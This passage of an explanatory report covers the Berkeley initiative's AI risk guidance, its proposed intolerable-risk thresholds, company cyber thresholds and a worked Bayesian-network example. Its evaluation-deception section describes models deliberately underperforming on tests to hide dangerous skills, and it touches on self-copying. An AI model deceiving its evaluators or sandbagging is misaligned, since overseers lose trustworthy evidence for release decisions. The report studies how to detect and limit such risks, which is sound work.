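There is much more evidence that people read the initiative's guidance than that they follow it. CLTC's own statements are the least useful evidence. The launch notice for the agentic profile, Bay Area Science's *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile*, calls the profile's approaches "effective", but no study has turned up that compares organisations that follow the profile with those that don't.

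Outside evidence consists mostly of listings and citations. The AI Standards Hub, a British website, lists Newman's taxonomy. A listing there, or in similar collections at NIST and the OECD, helps people find a document and suggests that someone thought it relevant, but does not show that anyone has used it.

The agentic profile got attention quickly. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026), a research paper on AI agents, cites it. Openlayer, which sells AI testing tools, recommends it to companies as a starting point, together with guidance from two US security agencies. Speeki's *Measuring agentic AI risk* uses it to explain how an organisation might perform NIST's "measure" function. Openlayer and Speeki both have a commercial interest in persuading companies that agents need more oversight, but they could have chosen other guidance.

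*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), written for auditors, lists three frameworks as its strongest references on agents, and Berkeley's is not one of them. One of the three, the Cloud Security Alliance's agentic profile of the NIST framework, competes directly with Berkeley's.

None of these sources names a company or public agency that has adopted the taxonomy or either profile. Some organizations may use them without saying so, since the documents are free and overlap with other standards. But a developer that followed all nine minimum steps would have good reason to tell its customers and regulators, and no such statement has turned up so far.

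NIST is revising its framework, according to a notice on NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). The initiative's guidance depends on the framework's numbered steps, so the initiative's researchers may have to redo much of the cross-referencing. The revision could also provide better evidence of their influence if NIST adopts some of their recommendations and credits them.

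## How would the initiative decide when an AI risk is too high?

In its profile for general-purpose AI, the initiative asks developers to decide in advance which risks they will not accept, but it lets them choose the level. In two later papers, its researchers tried to work out how to set intolerable risk thresholds, which are levels of risk, chosen in advance, at which development and release of an AI system should stop.

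### Capability and risk

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 technology companies promised to define the point at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable, and 27 countries and the EU said they would define thresholds too. Most companies chose capability thresholds, which describe something a model can do, such as helping a novice carry out a sophisticated attack. If a model reaches a threshold, the company adds safeguards or pauses its work.

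*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) describes a more direct alternative. A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable likelihood of a given amount of harm. For example, the threshold might be that a model must not raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. This is closer to what people care about, since the same capability may do little harm in a model that ten vetted researchers use and a great deal in one that anyone can download. But it requires an estimate of likelihood, and for rare catastrophes the plausible range may be too wide to tell whether a model exceeds the threshold.

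### The 2025 recommendations

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) was the initiative's first full attempt to define when an AI risk is too high. The researchers held a roundtable at Berkeley on 12 November 2024, published a draft that month, and held an online workshop on 16 December. Participants came from companies, universities, civil society and government, and did not necessarily endorse the results. The draft concentrated on malicious use. After the two events, the researchers added harms that build up through ordinary use, such as discrimination and job losses, and ended with eight categories of risk.

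| Risk | When Raman and colleagues would call it intolerable |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The model is substantially more useful to an attacker than existing sources |
| Cyberattacks | The model can help create new or highly sophisticated attacks, or attackers' methods outpace defences |
| Model autonomy | The model can copy itself, or substantially speeds up research in AI or other sensitive fields |
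| Persuasion and manipulation | AI-assisted fraud outpaces existing techniques, or misinformation causes immediate severe harm |
| Deception | The model can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators |
| Toxicity | The model produces illegal toxic content on request, or its output has strong links to large-scale violence |
| Discrimination | Bias exceeds accepted industry standards and leads to substantially different outcomes between groups |
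| Socioeconomic disruption | The model can displace many jobs without adequate support, leaving large groups with no means to live |

Raman and colleagues wanted thresholds that prevent harm before it happens, but several of these would not. A developer can test for self-copying before releasing a model, but nobody can observe violence or unequal outcomes until people have used it. The authors also wonder whether it is too late to set a threshold for misinformation, because people have grown used to a level they might once have rejected.

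They define risk as likelihood combined with severity. For severity, they suggest graded scales for deaths (0 to 10, 11 to 100, and so on) and for economic and property damage. For likelihood, they recommend starting with a small number of risk scenarios, each of which needs a probability, unlike the futures in Weber's scenario planning. An organisation can then decide which combinations of likelihood and severity it will not accept. The authors mostly leave that decision open, and some of their sample thresholds have "x%" and "y%" in place of numbers.

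For weapons, one version of the initiative's threshold is an increase of 25 percentage points in an attacker's estimated chance of success, compared with an attacker who has no AI. The initiative compares this to a "yellow line" that Anthropic used as an early warning, so its limit would be at about the level where Anthropic's concern began.

Raman and colleagues' treatment of uncertainty makes the threshold stricter than it looks. Suppose a study finds an increase of 18 points, with a confidence interval from 8 to 28 (these figures are invented). The average is below the threshold of 25, but the upper end of the interval is above it, and they say such an overlap should lead to more testing with a larger sample. A developer therefore could not clear a model with a small, imprecise study.

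They also want a margin of safety, especially for models that anyone can download. Users can get around nearly all built-in safeguards, so the authors would ignore safeguards when setting some thresholds. They also warn against comparing each model only with the previous one. If five releases in a row each add 5 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, the total increase is 25, even though each increase looks small.

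### Evaluation deception

Evaluation deception occurs when a model misleads the people testing it, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous skills. Raman and colleagues consider it intolerable because it undermines the other thresholds. A developer who tests whether a model can help with cyberattacks learns little if the model hides what it can do.

By early 2025, researchers had seen models behave this way in experiments. But methods for detecting deception directly, including attempts to read it from a model's internal workings, were not reliable enough for high-stakes decisions. The authors therefore looked for an earlier sign that evaluators could measure. They chose situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, because a model has to recognise a test before it can behave differently in one.

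Their provisional threshold is reached when a model can tell testing from real use at least 60 per cent of the time (guessing would be right about half the time). Its developer should then stop scaling it up and distrust its other test results, unless there is strong evidence that the model's aims match the developer's.

The threshold is so close to chance that the number of questions matters a great deal. A model guessing at random would get at least 12 out of 20 right about a quarter of the time, but at least 60 out of 100 only about 3 per cent of the time. The authors do not set a minimum number of questions.

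They raise a more serious difficulty, which is that a model that already recognises tests could answer these questions at random and still score 50 per cent. They therefore have little confidence in the 60 per cent figure and advise regulators to rely on the general rule in the table. But that rule depends on the words "substantially" and "persistently", and they themselves say a threshold should be specific enough for different evaluators to reach the same answer.

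A model could also exceed 60 per cent without ever deceiving anyone, so some developers would stop for no good reason. Raman and colleagues accept such false alarms because they want "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety.

### How companies' cyber thresholds compare

A year later, members of the same team looked more closely at one category of risk in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). The paper begins with two cases that Anthropic had reported. In early 2025 a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI agent to extort money from 17 organisations within a month. By November, a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a spying campaign.

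AI companies agree that this is a serious risk. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, every member firm lists advanced cyber threats in its safety framework. But the companies set different thresholds for when the risk is too high, as a selection from the paper's comparison shows.

| Company | Threshold, in brief |
|---|---|
| Amazon | "Material uplift" that lets a moderately skilled attacker find and exploit valuable new flaws |
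| Anthropic (version 2.2) | The ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks |
| Magic | Among other tests, at least a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's costs |
| Meta | Among other tests, finding and exploiting flaws that would take human experts a month or more to find |
| Microsoft ("high" risk) | "Meaningful uplift" for a low- to medium-skilled attacker |

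The Anthropic entry is already out of date. The company released a substantially changed policy on 24 February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's main justification was that catastrophic risk depends on what every leading developer does. This also supports Raman and colleagues' earlier point that governments should help set thresholds, since a rule covering every developer would not put a cautious one at a disadvantage.

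Jackson and colleagues find five faults in the companies' thresholds. Companies concentrate on spectacular new attacks, so they may overlook AI making ordinary ones cheaper and more common. They treat a threshold as a yes-or-no question and don't use probabilities. They don't define words such as "meaningful". Many compare a new model with earlier AI models rather than with what people could do without AI. And they often don't say whether they are judging a model on its own or as used by a skilled attacker with other tools.

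Exceptions include the figures from Magic and Meta. OpenAI once proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. It later dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues do not know why.

Their complaint about yes-or-no thresholds is only partly fair. A developer must either release a model or hold it back, so some cut-off is needed, and the initiative's own figures of 25 and 60 per cent are cut-offs too. Jackson and colleagues admit that the sample cyber threshold in their paper keeps some of the faults they criticise. For instance, it refers to a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape". They regard their method for measuring such a threshold as the paper's real contribution.

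### How a Bayesian network works

The method is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes and effects. Each point, called a node, stands for something uncertain, such as whether a company's email filter is strong or weak. Arrows run from causes to their effects, and each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its causes. When someone learns the state of one node, a program updates the others using Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

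Jackson and colleagues sketch a network for phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to get information or money. The network's nodes include how well an AI system writes and how well email filters work, and the last node is whether an employee opens a malicious email. The paper does not work through a calculation, so the numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a developer will release a model only if the probability that it leads to serious harm within a year is below 5 per cent. The network has three nodes: whether the model is highly capable of helping attackers, the result of a red-team test, and whether serious harm occurs. Arrows run from capability to the other two. The developer starts with these estimates:

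- There is a 20 per cent chance that the model is highly capable.
- The probability of serious harm is 10 per cent if it is highly capable and 1 per cent if it is not.
- The test flags 90 per cent of highly capable models, and wrongly flags 15 per cent of the others.

Before the test, the probability of serious harm is below the threshold:

(0.20 × 0.10) + (0.80 × 0.01) = 0.028, or 2.8 per cent

The test then flags the model. To revise the chance that the model is highly capable, the developer divides the probability of a correct flag by the probability of any flag:

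(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ [(0.20 × 0.90) + (0.80 × 0.15)] = 0.18 ÷ 0.30 = 0.60, or 60 per cent

The probability of serious harm rises with it:

(0.60 × 0.10) + (0.40 × 0.01) = 0.064, or 6.4 per cent

This is above 5 per cent, so the developer should hold the model back or reduce the risk. The developer can also use the network to estimate how much a safeguard might reduce the risk. For example, if better email filters cut the probability of harm from a highly capable model from 10 to 6 per cent, the total would fall to 4 per cent. If the test had not flagged the model, the total would have been about 1.3 per cent.

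The result depends heavily on the developer's initial estimate. If the developer had started with a 10 per cent chance that the model was highly capable, the same failed test would give a 4.6 per cent probability of serious harm, and the developer could release the model.

Jackson and colleagues considered other methods. They think that ratings of high, medium and low are too subjective to show small changes, and that fault trees, which trace an accident back to its causes, are hard to update. Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with random inputs, usually needs more historical data than anyone has on AI.

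### Where the numbers come from

A lack of data is also the main problem for Bayesian networks. There are few records of AI-enabled cyberattacks, so experts would have to supply many of the estimates. Jackson and colleagues argue that researchers have built useful networks with little data on ship collisions, chemical plant accidents and damage to ecosystems. They would combine expert opinion with test results and incident reports, give more weight to estimates that experts are confident in, and revise the estimates as evidence arrives. They caution that industry reports may exaggerate some threats to increase demand for security products.

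This is a reasonable answer, but Jackson and colleagues concede that there is no standard way yet to turn a test result into a probability. In the example, nobody knows how to obtain the 90 and 15 per cent figures, and the developer cannot update anything without them.

Another group had already tried to estimate the numbers. S. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks and asked experts how AI would change the number of attackers, their chances of success and the damage. (S. Barrett is not the initiative's Anthony Barrett.) Members of the project, which the research organisation SaferAI led, defended the approach in *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They cited a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, which found that the main risk came from events that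 seemed minor. The study drew intense criticism and regulators partly rejected it, but the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 began with such events.

One commenter thought cybersecurity experts would estimate the total damage better if asked for it directly, because a detailed model might leave out something important, such as criminals launching many more attacks once attacks prove profitable. The SaferAI team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a detailed model also shows where the risk comes from. The team admitted that it had not compared the two methods and that its models treated all the factors as independent.

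The commenter may well be right about accuracy, but a better reason to use a network is that it shows where people disagree. In the example, two people who arrive at 6.4 and 4.6 per cent can see that they differ only on the first estimate, and can argue about that.

Capabilities may also change faster than anyone can update a network. Jackson and colleagues say that researchers would need to review the arrows as well as the probabilities, which takes dedicated staff. They suggest checking whether a network given only earlier data would have predicted later attacks, such as the two that Anthropic reported. That would be a good test, though a few attacks would be weak evidence about the probability of rare disasters.

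### Who chooses the tolerable level?

Nobody can use a network to justify the 5 per cent limit in the example. Jackson and colleagues call the choice of limit a societal question, and note that the people exposed to AI-enabled attacks have little control over the companies and governments that make the decisions. Raman and colleagues want governments, rather than industry, to decide how much harm is acceptable and to require developers to show that their models stay below that level. They cite a survey in which between 51 and 78 per cent of AI experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds.

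They add that damage a rich country could afford to repair might be a catastrophe in a poorer one. It is unclear whose limit would apply to a model that people use worldwide. The initiative has also discussed the choice between company thresholds and government "red lines" at a public online event, according to Bay Area Science's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*.

### Has anyone adopted the proposals?

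No source found so far reports that a developer or government has adopted the 2025 thresholds or used the initiative's Bayesian method to decide on a release. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI do agree to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). According to Jackson and colleagues, California's SB 53 also requires developers of the most advanced models to specify thresholds for catastrophic risk. Neither is evidence of the initiative's influence. A draft of the EU code did influence the initiative's work, since Raman and colleagues cited it as one reason for widening their own categories.

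Experts have not settled on particular numbers either. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks, but that these "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds" and truly independent audits.
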